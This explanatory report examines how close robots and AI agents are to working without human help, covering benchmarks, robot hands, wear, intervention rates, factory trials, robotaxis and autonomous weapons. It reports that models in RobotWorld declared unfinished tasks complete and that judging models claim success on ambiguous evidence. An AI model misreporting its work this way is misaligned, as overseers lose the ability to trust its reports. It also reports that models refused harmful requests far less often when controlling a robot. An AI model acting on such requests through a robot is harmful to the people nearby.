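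In HumanCLAW, another simulated benchmark, the model controls a humanoid that has to find and reach things in a house, using supplied skills such as walking, turning and climbing stairs. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, the best of nine models found its target in 64.9% of episodes but completed the task in only 16.8%. The failures came from losing track of the humanoid's body, not from failing to recognise the target. Walking skills are therefore not enough if the planning layer tracks the body's position poorly.

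A third study, *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested ten models on 1,000 cases and found a similar gap between seeing and doing. Qwen-Max nearly matched Astra on questions about spatial relations, with 68.9% correct against 69.4%. But in tasks that required handling objects, Qwen-Max succeeded 9.3% of the time and Astra 41.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on these tasks, at 47.8%.

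General models do far better on narrower sets of tasks, where they have outperformed trained policies. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports 94.0% for Astra on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 53.0% for π0.5 in a different set-up. Astra's score was partly due to π0.5, which it could call from the programs it wrote. On RoboMME, which tests whether a robot can use what it saw earlier, Astra scored 92.1%, while the best entry on the public leaderboard scored 60.8%. These suites mostly involve an arm at a table, whereas a robot that had to keep a building running would face a mix of tasks closer to RobotWorld's.

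### Why one model scores both 22% and 85%

Even on a single benchmark, a score may reveal little about the model. Published results for Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for robot arms, run from 22% to 85%. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* traces much of the spread to what each team gave the model:

| Score | Help and conditions |
|---|---|
| 22.48% | A written recipe for each task; direct control of the gripper |
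| 37.82% | The same recipes, lessons from practice scenes and more reasoning |
| 46.9% | A library of tools developed on the benchmark's own tasks |
| 69.9% | A small set of general tools, with no guidance on particular tasks |
| 81.9% | Demonstrations in the prompt and up to ten times the usual number of steps |
| 85.0% | The same general tools as in the 69.9% result, plus about a page of guidance per task |

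The page of guidance alone added about 15 percentage points. A robot facing an unexpected job would have no such page unless a person or another program had written one.

Step limits also affect scores. One system's success rate fell from 47.1% to 1.0% when evaluators applied RoboDojo's own step limit, because 97 of its 99 successes had come after that point. Scores also depend on whether the agent receives a signal when it succeeds. When evaluators removed that signal, the average scores of two systems dropped from 83.2 to 63.5 and from 42.0 to 26.1, because the agents had to judge for themselves when to stop.

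The same problem affects trained policies. π0.5 scored 12.8% on LIBERO-PRO in the comparison by Galanti and colleagues and 53.0% in the other set-up. The most informative scores for a robot meant to work alone would come from tests without recipes or success signals, in a world that keeps moving.

### What happens when the world does not wait

Many simulators pause while a model decides what to do. One study of RoboDojo estimated that its tasks allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, but that the model spent an average of 55 minutes computing. In another simulation, Astra took 39.86 seconds per call to guide a walking robot. A 30-second walk needed 250 calls, which comes to more than two and a half hours.

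Pausing a simulation while a model decides can hide collisions that would happen in real time. In the RT-Safe benchmark, eight models steered through a simulated city, first with the world paused during each decision and then with it running. On the hardest routes, the share of attempts that were both successful and safe fell from 19.8% with pauses to 0.7% without them. The models reached their destinations about as often as before, but collisions rose 12.3-fold. Astra took 7.7 seconds per decision on these routes, long enough for a vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour to cover 64 metres.

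*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes that tests report the age of the information behind each action:

observation age = time the action takes effect − time the sensor captured the scene.

If a camera records an empty doorway and the robot starts to move through it eight seconds later, the observation age is eight seconds. This delay includes the model's processing time and any delays in the network, software and motors.

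Delay does less damage in some settings. In another benchmark, Embodied First Exam, Astra solved 23 of 54 tasks with moving surroundings when the clock was stopped and 17 when it was running. A cup on a shelf will usually still be there after 20 seconds, so slow planning may only make the task take longer. With one real robot arm, though, coding agents took about 30 minutes on tasks that a person finishes in 20 seconds.

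More reasoning does not always improve a robot's performance enough to justify the delay. On one benchmark, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to extra-high improved its success rate from 72.7% to 74.5%, but made each decision take 2.6 times as long. Engineers are instead moving work out of the slow general model. Some systems run a trained policy by default and consult the general model only when something goes wrong. In others, the general model writes and tests a skill in advance, and the skill then runs without it. These designs suit routine work best, because the robot still has to wait for the general model when it meets something new.

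### Why software is an easier place to act

The models that struggle in RobotWorld can write and repair large programs. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* attributes much of the difference to four conditions that help software agents and are weak or missing in the physical world: the agent can read the state of its environment, it can check outcomes, data is abundant, and resets are easy.

A robot has only a partial view of its surroundings through imperfect sensors, whereas a coding agent can read exactly what is in a file. A camera image, for example, does not show how heavy or slippery an object is. Models are also poor at noticing what they have not seen. When researchers asked questions that the available views could not answer, the best general model recognised 42.79% of them as unanswerable, compared with 91.17% for people.

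Software also offers quick ways to check outcomes, such as running a program's tests. A robot has to gather evidence that a shelf is secure or a surface is clean, and another AI model may need to assess it. These models tend to report success when the pictures are ambiguous. This weakens both supervision and training, because undetected failures are rewarded in the same way as undetected cheating.

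The difference in data is just as large. Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, learned from 54 million public repositories of code that people had written for other reasons. For the robot dataset DROID, 50 people on three continents spent a year collecting 76,000 recordings, totalling about 350 hours.

An AI agent that breaks a program can restore the last working version and try again, thousands of times if necessary, but a robot that drops a glass jar can't undo the damage and has to deal with the broken glass.

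*World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much resets help a model learn to control a robot. A general model watched one demonstration of each of 50 simulated tasks and practised in a simulator that it could restart at will. It wrote down what it learned as text, and its weights stayed the same. On new scenes it succeeded 83.4% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the best trained policy, which had learned from 50 demonstrations. The success rate of another policy, trained only on tidy scenes, fell from 77.8% to 1.9% when the researchers randomised the surroundings.

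Besides resets, the simulator provided an exact account of what had gone wrong in a failed practice attempt, which a real kitchen cannot provide. In the final tests, the model had only the kinds of information a real robot could collect. Fang and colleagues also transferred some of its notes to a physical two-armed robot. The method depends on a simulator that behaves like the real task, but simulators are still poor at representing fluids, soft materials and wear.

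People can also create some of the conditions a robot needs by changing its surroundings. In Amazon's warehouses, for example, robots find their position by reading stickers on the floor. Machines running their own site could label every part and put sensors in every fixture. This would help most with planned work. After a pipe burst or a rack collapsed, objects would no longer match their labels or the stored map, and a robot would again have to work out the situation from partial evidence.

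### Refusing in words and in action

A model's good behaviour in conversation may not carry over to controlling a robot either. In the RoboHarm test, researchers gave six leading models harmful requests, first as text and then while the models directly controlled a real robot's gripper. The models refused 72% of the requests in text but only 18% when controlling the robot. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that a second study found a similar gap.

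People made these requests, so the results do not show machines causing harm without direction. But they suggest that developers cannot rely on the restraint a model learned in chat to carry over when it controls a robot without instructions. For example, a model that would advise against taking a neighbour's parcel might still direct a robot arm to pick it up.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends putting some safeguards outside the model, including checks before each movement and fixed limits on force and speed in the lower layers. These would still work if the planning layer failed. However, a force limit would not prevent harmful actions that take little force, such as handing a child a cup of bleach.

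## What robot bodies can do and how long they last

Some humanoid robots can already run faster than people. In August 2026 a Chinese humanoid reached 12.66 metres per second, beating Usain Bolt's record, before crashing into a wall, according to The Economist's *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots*. Robot hands are much further behind human ability. Machines that had to maintain themselves would need capable hands more than speed, because most repair and assembly is done by hand.

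### Human hands and robot hands

A human hand has roughly 20 to 27 degrees of freedom, or separate ways its joints can move, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks cites 1979 research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of the hand, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

The best robot hands have nearly as many joints as human hands. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that leading models are converging on 20 to 22 independently powered joints. Adding more may not help much. The electronics company Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and reported that hands with 17 to 21 powered joints had 15 to 38% higher average success at holding objects stably than hands with 6 to 15, with little further gain beyond 23.

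Designers have three main ways to move a robot's fingers, and each has a drawback. A small motor in every joint gives precise control but limited force, and the motors run hot. Motors in the forearm can pull on tendons instead, which keeps the fingers light, but tendons stretch and need re-tightening. Rigid linkages are strong and cheap, but they tie joints together, so the fingers can't move as freely.

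Pei lists these specifications, which come from makers or the press:

| Hand | Powered joints | Force | Touch sensing | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linkerbot O6 | 6 | Over 3 kg per finger | Not stated | About $930 |
| Unitree Dex5-S | 22 | Not stated | On the Pro version | About $6,500 |
| Wuji Hand | 20 | About 15 newtons at the fingertip | Not stated | About $16,000 |
| Sharpa Wave | 22 | 20 newtons at the fingertip | An array on each finger | Not stated |
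| Xiaomi hand | 21 | Not stated | 1,500 sensing points | Not stated |
| Shadow Dexterous Hand | 20 | Not stated | Several options | Over $100,000 |

Figures for robot hands are hard to compare. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, found that nobody outside the maker had measured the joints, force, weight or price of most hands, and that "fingertip force" can mean any of six different measurements. The maker of the Shadow hand, long a standard research model, asks buyers to discuss the price, so the available figure comes from other people's tables. One such table, in *DexRemo* (2026), lists the hand at $300,000.

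A robot hand with the right joints can still be weak. BiDexHand, an open-source design, can form all 33 grasps in a standard list, but its fingertips exert an average peak force of only 2.14 newtons, about the weight of a large apple.

Speed is less of an obstacle. The Allegro hand, the robot hand researchers use most, exchanges data 333 times a second, enough for 24 corrections in the 74 milliseconds a person's grip takes to respond to a slip. The software is often slower; a learned policy for another hand, LEAP, updated 20 times a second, which allows one correction in that time, and π0.7 goes even longer between batches of movements. Some newer systems therefore add a fast control layer beneath the policy to respond to contact, though that layer still needs a sensor that can detect the slip.

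### Why touch matters

Pushing a plug into a socket shows what touch adds to sight. As the plug nears the socket, the hand blocks the camera's view. If the plug is a millimetre off, it hits the rim. The camera image barely changes, but the force on the fingertips does, and its direction indicates which way to move the plug. A person eases off, slides the plug until it drops into place, and then pushes. A robot that only follows a planned path may push harder against the rim until something bends.

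Benjie Holson, a roboticist whom Brooks quotes, guessed from videos that robots trained on demonstrations were precise to within about one to three centimetres. That is good enough for folding a towel but far too coarse for inserting a plug.

Both mechanical design and sensing can improve how well robots handle objects. Pei describes a gripper with a joint of adjustable stiffness that had 60% higher success than a rigid gripper at putting a peg in a hole, because the joint gives a little and lets the peg slide into place. In a system that matched a robot hand to a wearable controller, fingertip sensors raised success by an average of 25%.

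Few learned policies use touch. Abuelsamen surveyed 113 methods for teaching robot hands and found only eight in which the working policy read touch sensors on the physical hand. Almost none of those eight used high-resolution sensors, and some recorded only whether a sensor was touching something.

### Brooks's case against learning from video

In September 2025 Brooks argued that today's humanoids will not learn dexterity, however much money investors spend on training them. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

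1. Machine learning transformed speech recognition, image labelling and text generation, but in each case engineers first put the raw data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands.
2. That preparation drew on long experience of recording, storing and sending speech, pictures and writing. Nobody has comparable technology for touch.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch.
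4. Companies such as Figure and Tesla train their humanoids on videos of people's hands, which show movement but not force.
5. The training data therefore lack what the robots most need to learn.

Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He has a stake in this, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

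For the third step he cites two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. The videos show how much touch helps, but she still lit the match, using her eyes and the feeling left in the rest of her hand and arm. However, she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips, which a robot does not have.

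A common reply is that a robot does not need human skin. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, compares the problem to self-driving cars. A car's camera cannot do everything an eye does, but lidar and radar make up for some of the difference. A robot hand might similarly combine a pressure sensor with infrared.

Researchers have already built several substitutes for skin:

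- Springs in a hand's tendons can reveal when a finger makes contact and how stiff an object is, without cameras or touch sensors.
- A hand driven by artificial muscles can detect a grasp from its own electric current.
- An Allegro hand with no camera turned objects in its fingers using 16 sensors that could register only "touching" or "not touching".
- A small camera behind a soft gel fingertip can photograph the dents an object makes. One such sensor, DIGIT, costs about $15 to make in batches of a thousand.

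The gel sensor also weakens the second step of Brooks's argument, because it turns touch into pictures that a computer can store and replay. The 16-sensor hand can turn an object without thousands of receptors, but threading a needle or seating a delicate connector might need many more than 16.

Evidence on training data is mixed. In EgoScale, one study in Pei's survey, robots did better as researchers added more hours of first-person video, which counts against the strongest version of Brooks's argument. In Liber-0, another study in the survey, 10,000 hours of recordings from gloves worked better than 2 million hours of web video. This supports Brooks's view that the kind of data matters more than the amount, but gloves also record finger positions more accurately, so touch may not explain the difference. In a third study, people controlling a robot hand through a vision-based system never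 managed to wipe a whiteboard or type.

Robots have also begun to handle materials that need a delicate grip. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that machines from the Chinese company Aitu successfully separate pieces of fabric 97% of the time, by the company's own count. That figure covers one type of product and one type of fabric. Lou Lingtong, the company's general manager, says adapting to unfamiliar materials remains a key problem.

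Brooks was probably wrong if he meant that video teaches robots nothing useful about handling objects. His point about recording touch has held up better. Robot hands use many kinds of touch sensor, and Pei notes that this makes it hard to reuse data from one kind on another. Touch data has no standard file format, as images do, that would let researchers pool their recordings.

### Power and computing

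Batteries limit most humanoids to two to four hours of work, while factory shifts last eight to twelve, according to *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026* (Blake, 2026). *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (Thomas Black, 2026) reports that the newest machines from the American company Agility Robotics charge faster and run longer than earlier ones.

Running time is the energy in the battery divided by the power the robot draws:

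hours = battery capacity ÷ power.

Suppose a humanoid robot has a 2-kilowatt-hour battery, and its motors, sensors and basic control use an average of 500 watts. It can run for 4 hours (2,000 watt-hours ÷ 500 watts). If an on-board computer for a large AI model draws another 500 watts, the battery lasts 2 hours. These are round figures for illustration, not measurements of a particular robot.

If recharging takes two hours, the first robot can work 16 hours a day and the second only 12. A bigger battery would help, but it would add weight. With a spare battery that charges while the other is in use, either robot could work almost continuously, provided that it or another machine could swap them. The first would then use about 12 kilowatt-hours a day and the second about 24. A robot arm bolted to the floor has none of these problems because it can draw power from the mains.

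Running the model on remote computers would save the second robot's extra 500 watts, but those computers would still use electricity, and the robot would depend on its network connection. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that several open models for robot planning have between 2 and 30 billion weights, and some come in versions meant to run on the robot itself.

A compromise is to handle balance, grip and emergency stops on board and leave only the planning to remote computers. During an outage, such a robot could stay upright and keep hold of a cup, but it would receive no new plans. If no people were left, machines would also have to maintain the network and the remote computers.

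### How long the parts last

Robot hands wear out quickly under heavy use. Pei reports that a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, while makers rate leading hands for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. At that rate, a hand would last 30 to 62 days, less than the thirteen weeks that Amazon's Proteus, which has no hands, runs between services.

If a hand with that lifespan cost $6,500, replacing it would cost about $38,000 to $79,000 a year. The cost could be much lower if a technician could replace a single finger or motor. It could also be higher, because makers' ratings often leave out the load. Companies that install robots reported that some popular hands failed after about 50 grasps of a five-kilogram object.

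A robot hand's sense of touch can fail before its other parts. In a durability test of ORCA, an open-source hand, the silicone skin on two fingertips degraded after about 2,000 to 4,000 grasps. Sensor wires in three fingertips snapped after about 4,500 to 7,000, which is less than one day's work at the warehouse rate. The sensors could detect forces as small as 0.05 newtons before the damage, but one degraded fingertip did not respond until the force reached 6.38 newtons. ORCA is a cheap research hand, so a factory model might do better, but any touch sensor has to be placed where the hand wears most.

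Other parts of the arm wear out too. Figure reported that the forearm failed most often when it tried its humanoids at a BMW plant. Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Economist, says that Reflex Robotics wants its robots' joints to last 20 million bends. At 10,000 bends a day, such a joint would last about five and a half years.

Life.ru mentions whole humanoids costing up to $20,000, while Blake puts the cost of manufacturing an industrial one at $30,000 to $150,000. Even a cheap robot may be expensive to run if its hands need replacing every few months.

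### How wear affects control

A robot's parts can stop moving the way the software expects long before they break. Motors heat up as they work, and a hot motor has to reduce its force to avoid damage. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) simulates a joint that has its full capacity up to 43°C but only 5% of it at 75°C. Motors also have less force available when the voltage drops, as it can when a battery runs low or several motors pull hard at once.

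Gears develop play, a gap between their teeth that the motor has to take up before the joint moves. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) includes a setting for an aged joint with 0.013 radians of play, about three-quarters of a degree. At the end of a 70-centimetre arm, that is an error of 9 millimetres, enough to miss a socket. Calibration can also drift. If someone knocks a camera, for instance, the robot may reach to one side of a cup it is trying to pick up.

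Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, measured the effects of such changes. They kept a set of simulated tabletop tasks the same and altered only the robot's hardware and setup, in eleven ways that included moving a camera, weakening the motors' response and wearing down the gripper's pads. Each change had five levels of severity, from everyday drift to a very different setup. The policies controlling the robot had no information about the changes.

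Small drift did little harm. The pooled success rate of eight policies was 93.2% with the original setup and 91.4% at the first level of drift. It then fell to 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and finally 50.9% as drift increased. The last figure includes cases such as a camera mount twisted by 25 degrees or motors responding up to 50% too strongly or weakly, so it does not represent ordinary wear.

Moving the main camera reduced success rates the most. False readings of the arm's position had almost no effect when only the policies received them, because the policies relied mainly on their cameras. When Cui and colleagues fed similar errors to the controller that moves the arm, one policy's success rate fell from 96% to 47%.

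Training on varied images made another policy more tolerant of camera faults, but not of faults that don't show up in camera images. Poor calibration between camera and arm barely affected X-VLA, a policy that outputs a position for the hand to reach rather than a step from its current position. This may let it keep correcting the remaining error.

The tests covered one fault at a time and left out heat, gear play and voltage drop. Several small faults at once could do more harm than any one alone.

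Software can compensate for some wear if it has information about the damage. In simulations described in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), a policy that received a health reading for each joint succeeded 5.9 to 15.2 percentage points more often on arm tasks than an ordinary policy. A policy trained with worn joints but without health readings did consistently worse than the one with readings. No policy can compensate for motors that are too weak to hold the load.

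Robot skills are also harder to copy than software because robots differ from one another. According to *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026), a laboratory can download a trained policy, run it on a task from its training, and still see it fail almost every time. The weights are identical, but the laboratory's gripper, camera or controller may differ from those used in training. Machines that copied a policy into a newly built body might have to recalibrate the body or retrain the policy before it worked.

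### Do minds or bodies hold robots back?

Ajeya Cotra thinks humanoid robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies, as she believes self-driving cars were. She thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, thinks the chance within twenty years is less than 10%. He cites problems with robots' hands, energy use, durability and repair costs.

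Chinese robot makers mostly agree with Cotra on this point. *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026) reports that half a dozen executives and researchers told Reuters the country's humanoids have excellent hardware but lack the intelligence for general work. "The robots' IQ is too low," said Tang Wenbin, who runs the robotics company Yuanli Lingji. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun said at Davos in January that none of the companies building humanoids had any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful.

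Matt Culver, a mechanical engineer quoted in Instrumental's *Humanoids are Hitting the Factory Floor. Is the Technology There?*, instead calls hardware "the limiting factor".

One way to test these claims is to have a person control the robot. If it then works well, the body is good enough and the software is the problem. At a training centre in Liuzhou that Reuters visited, people used headsets and handheld controllers to guide humanoids through jobs such as packaging noodles. A novice might need 300 attempts to produce one usable movement, and an experienced trainer might need 50. The robots did poorly even under human control, which counts against the executives' explanation. This evidence is not decisive, because the controls may be clumsy and a movement only counts as usable if it is good enough to serve as training data.

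Simulated robot bodies never overheat or wear out, but the models controlling them in RobotWorld still failed most of their tasks. They repeated useless actions and reported unfinished tasks as complete, which better hardware alone would not have prevented.

Intelligence and hardware both limit today's robots, and improving one can partly make up for the other. Lee suggests that large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines with, for example, bigger knobs. Cotra wants to know whether robots lack good hands because nobody can build them or because nobody has found it profitable to do so.

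Lee's case is strongest on durability. He gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. A more intelligent robot might strain the elbow less, but once the motor failed, the arm would be unusable until a person or another machine replaced the motor.

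## How long machines can work without human help

How long a machine can work alone depends mostly on how often small failures happen and who deals with them. Worn-out motors are rarely the reason a person has to step in. If a warehouse robot makes 10,000 grasps a day and 2% of them fail, it misses or drops something 200 times a day, while its hand may last a month or two.

Engineers measure unattended work in three main ways:

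- success per operation, the share of attempts at one action, such as fitting a nut, that turn out right;
- time between interventions, the average time a machine runs before a person has to help it;
- people per machine, the number of workers a fleet needs divided by the number of machines.

A robot can have a high success rate and still need help often. If two robots both succeed 99% of the time, but one performs ten operations a minute and the other performs one, the faster robot will need help ten times as often. The number of interventions reported also depends on what a company counts as an intervention. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends that researchers decide before a trial which kinds of help are permitted and how to count them. It adds that finishing a long script proves little if a person had to keep repairing the plan.

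### The arithmetic of intervention

Suppose a robot performs one operation a minute and succeeds 98% of the time. It fails once in every 50 operations, so it needs help about every 50 minutes. For a fleet, the average number of people busy helping is

helpers = N × r × (1 − p) × t / 60,

where N is the number of robots, r the operations each performs per hour, p the success rate and t the minutes a person spends on each call. The table applies this to 1,000 robots that each perform one operation a minute, with five minutes of help per failure.

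| Success per operation | Average time between calls, per robot | Calls per hour, whole fleet | Helpers busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 minutes | 6,000 | 500 |
| 98% | 50 minutes | 1,200 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 17 hours | 60 | 5 |
| 99.99% | 7 days | 6 | 0.5 |

Going from 98% to 99.99% cuts the help needed from 100 people to one person working half-time. A robot that looks nearly perfect in a short video may therefore still be uneconomic.

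It is also hard to show that a robot has reached 99.99%. As a rule of thumb, a tester needs about 30,000 operations without a failure to be 95% confident of it. At one a minute, that takes three weeks of continuous work.

The averages assume failures are spread evenly over time. A power cut or a faulty software update could stop all 1,000 robots at once, and 100 helpers would then need 50 minutes to handle 1,000 five-minute calls. One helper, more than enough for the 99.99% fleet on an ordinary day, would need 83 hours.

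With no helpers, and if each failure stopped a robot for good, about 360 of the 1,000 robots in the 99.99% fleet would still be running after a week and about 18 after four weeks. A business can accept needing half a helper, but machines that had to run without people would need some other way to deal with every failure.

### Recovering without a person

Many failures don't need a person, because the robot can notice that something went wrong and try again. At the 98% success rate, a robot that corrects 90% of its failures needs help in only 2 of every 1,000 operations. The time between calls rises from 50 minutes to more than eight hours, and the fleet needs 10 helpers instead of 100. If the robots corrected 99.5% of their failures, the fleet would need only half of one helper's time, even if first attempts succeeded no more often.

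Retrying often helps less than simple arithmetic suggests, because the cause of the first failure remains. If a second attempt also succeeded 98% of the time, whatever had caused the first failure, a single retry would raise the success rate to 99.96%. But a robot that missed a part because glare blinded its camera will probably miss it again unless it changes its approach.

The robot also has to detect the failure. If it doesn't, it sends a bad part down the line and nobody is called to help until later, when the fault may be harder to fix. But a detector that is too sensitive also wastes time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a calculation for robots that stop and reset whenever the detector raises an alarm. Even with an idealised detector, needless resets would waste more time than early detection saved if false alarms occurred more than 2.0% to 3.3% of the time.

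### Humanoids on a factory shift

Xiaomi has published some of the most detailed figures on humanoids in a working factory. In March 2026, the robots began what the company called an "internship", which TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot ‘Interns’ Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) describes as a careful, supervised trial. They loaded self-tapping nuts at a station in Xiaomi's electric-car plant. They worked for three hours on a 76-second cycle and succeeded 90.2% of the time, according to eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial*.

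If each cycle counts as one attempt, the station had a failure about every 13 minutes. Xiaomi's *Results Announcement for the Three and Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the success rate at the same station had reached 98% by July, which is about one failure an hour.

Xiaomi says this left the robots one percentage point behind human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). That would mean human workers get about 99% of these operations right, far short of 99.99%. But a worker who fumbles one nut in a hundred does not need a helper every two hours, because people usually notice and correct their own mistakes. For this kind of job, improving how robots recover from mistakes may matter more than raising their success rate.

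In November Xiaomi announced that its humanoids had worked an eight-hour shift for the first time. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) reports that they sorted side covers for the cars' centre consoles, met the station's requirements for a full day's production and corrected errors by themselves. Xiaomi's latest published success rate for sorting side covers is 90%, from July. The rise from 90.2% to 98% quoted in some coverage of the shift was for loading nuts.

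Maxam (2026), in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, writes that Xiaomi claimed no person had intervened, but that the company gave neither the number of parts sorted nor the success rate for the shift. At a 90% success rate and one operation a minute, an eight-hour shift would include 48 failures. If no person intervened, either the robots had improved a great deal since July or they corrected dozens of mistakes themselves. Xiaomi also did not explain how it kept the batteries charged, but Maxam cites a blog post for the detail that the robots recharged twice, after about three and six hours. Two humanoids reportedly shared the work with wheeled robots.

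The shift is good evidence that humanoids can keep up with one station for a working day. It is weaker evidence of how long they can run between interventions, because one shift without a call for help could be luck. A robot that needed help every eight hours on average would still get through about a third of its eight-hour shifts without any. Twenty shifts in a row without help would be much more convincing.

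### What people do in automated factories

Conventional factory robots have worked for decades with few interventions, largely because people arrange the factory around them. Each part arrives in the same position, a fixture holds it still, and a fence keeps everyone out. Some plants can run a night shift with the lights off, but people still design and adjust the fixtures, reprogram the machines when the product changes, clear jams, investigate defects and carry out maintenance. As the machines get better at routine work, more of the remaining human work consists of handling exceptions.

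Newer robots are supposed to need less of this preparation. In a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP, the Chinese company AGIBOT says its G2 robot needed no custom tooling and took 36 hours to integrate into a production line. The company reports a success rate above 99.9%, up to 310 units an hour, and more than 140 hours of "cumulative continuous operation" with "minimal human intervention".

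At a success rate of exactly 99.9% and 310 units an hour, the line would have a failure about every three hours, or around 43 in 140 hours. AGIBOT also puts the loss from downtime below 4%, or up to about five and a half hours over the same period. It is unclear from the release how often a person stepped in, and the "cumulative" hours may not have come from a single unbroken run. An operation takes 19 to 20 seconds, so one robot would finish about 185 units an hour, not 310, unless it handled more than one at a time.

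These figures are still much better than Xiaomi's, though the jobs may not be equally hard. Carmakers elsewhere are at an earlier stage. Humanoids were in field tests at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in August 2026. In The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026), experts warn that such machines may not deliver the efficiency their makers promise.

### Driverless taxis

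Driverless taxis work in a much less controlled setting than a factory, and there are far more of them than humanoids. Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs the largest fleet in the United States. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Bloomberg estimated that more than 1,200 of the cars were in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, according to Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*.

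Waymo's cars have no one at the wheel, and each spends hours a day among pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers. They are the largest demonstration in robotics of machines carrying out a task autonomously. But The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations they have no script for.

A self-driving car that cannot resolve a situation can ask a person in a remote centre for help. The person looks through the car's cameras and answers a question, such as whether a lane is closed, or suggests a path, and the car does the driving. This takes less labour than steering the car remotely, because one person can serve many cars that seldom ask for help. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) still lists teleoperators among the things Waymo needs to grow.

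The formula for robots works for cars too. Suppose each of 4,000 cars needed five minutes of remote help once every eight hours. That would make 500 calls an hour and keep about 42 people busy. If better software cut the number of calls to a tenth, about four people could handle the same fleet.

Better software would reduce the physical work much less. People clean the cabins and sensors, plug the cars in, change tyres, repair damage and fetch cars that have broken down. If this took 20 minutes per car per day, 4,000 cars would need about 1,300 hours of labour a day, or 167 eight-hour shifts. A fleet of 20,000 would need more than 800 shifts. On these illustrative numbers, a company could almost eliminate remote help and still employ hundreds of people to look after its cars.

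The calls would also come in clusters. If a power cut knocked out the traffic lights across a city, hundreds of cars might send requests for help within minutes, and the waiting cars could block the streets. To work without people, the cars would have to handle such days as well as average ones.

### Weapons that act after launch

Some weapons already operate for hours without human commands. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, searches for radar transmissions and attacks their source with no further instruction. People decide before launch where it will search and what kind of signal counts as a target, but the drone selects which radar to hit and when.

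The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further input. The directive sets no general numerical limits on time or area, so a drone's freedom to act depends on the commander and the mission.

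Outsiders can rarely tell how much a drone did without human control. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made drone that could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had picked a human target by itself. Wreckage and video look much the same whether a person or software selected the target, and armies have reasons to keep the answer secret.

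A single-use drone only has to work once, so it does not need to recharge, repair itself or run for a month without a fault. The difficulties that keep factory robots dependent on people therefore offer little protection against autonomous weapons. People still build, transport and launch the drones, but a few people can launch many of them.

### The human labour out of sight

Robots that appear to work alone may depend on people. Someone may be controlling the robot remotely during a demonstration, or may have reset the scene between attempts so that a video shows only the one that worked. Even in careful research, a person is often close by. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends, as a minimum standard, a test protocol that keeps an operator at the emergency stop throughout every trial. That is sensible for safety, but the trial alone cannot show what would happen if nobody were there.

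People do much of the labour before the robot starts work, when they produce the recordings that train its policy. The training centre in Liuzhou has more than 100 humanoids, and about a dozen trainers were guiding some of them when Reuters visited, according to *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*. If each attempt took 30 seconds, a novice who needed 300 attempts to produce one usable movement would spend two and a half hours on it, and an experienced trainer who needed 50 would spend 25 minutes.

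The regional government awarded an $18 million contract for the centre's humanoids and related equipment. The centre hopes to sell its data to factories, but three staff members told Reuters that it had no clear way to make a profit, because its costs were high and the data sold cheaply.

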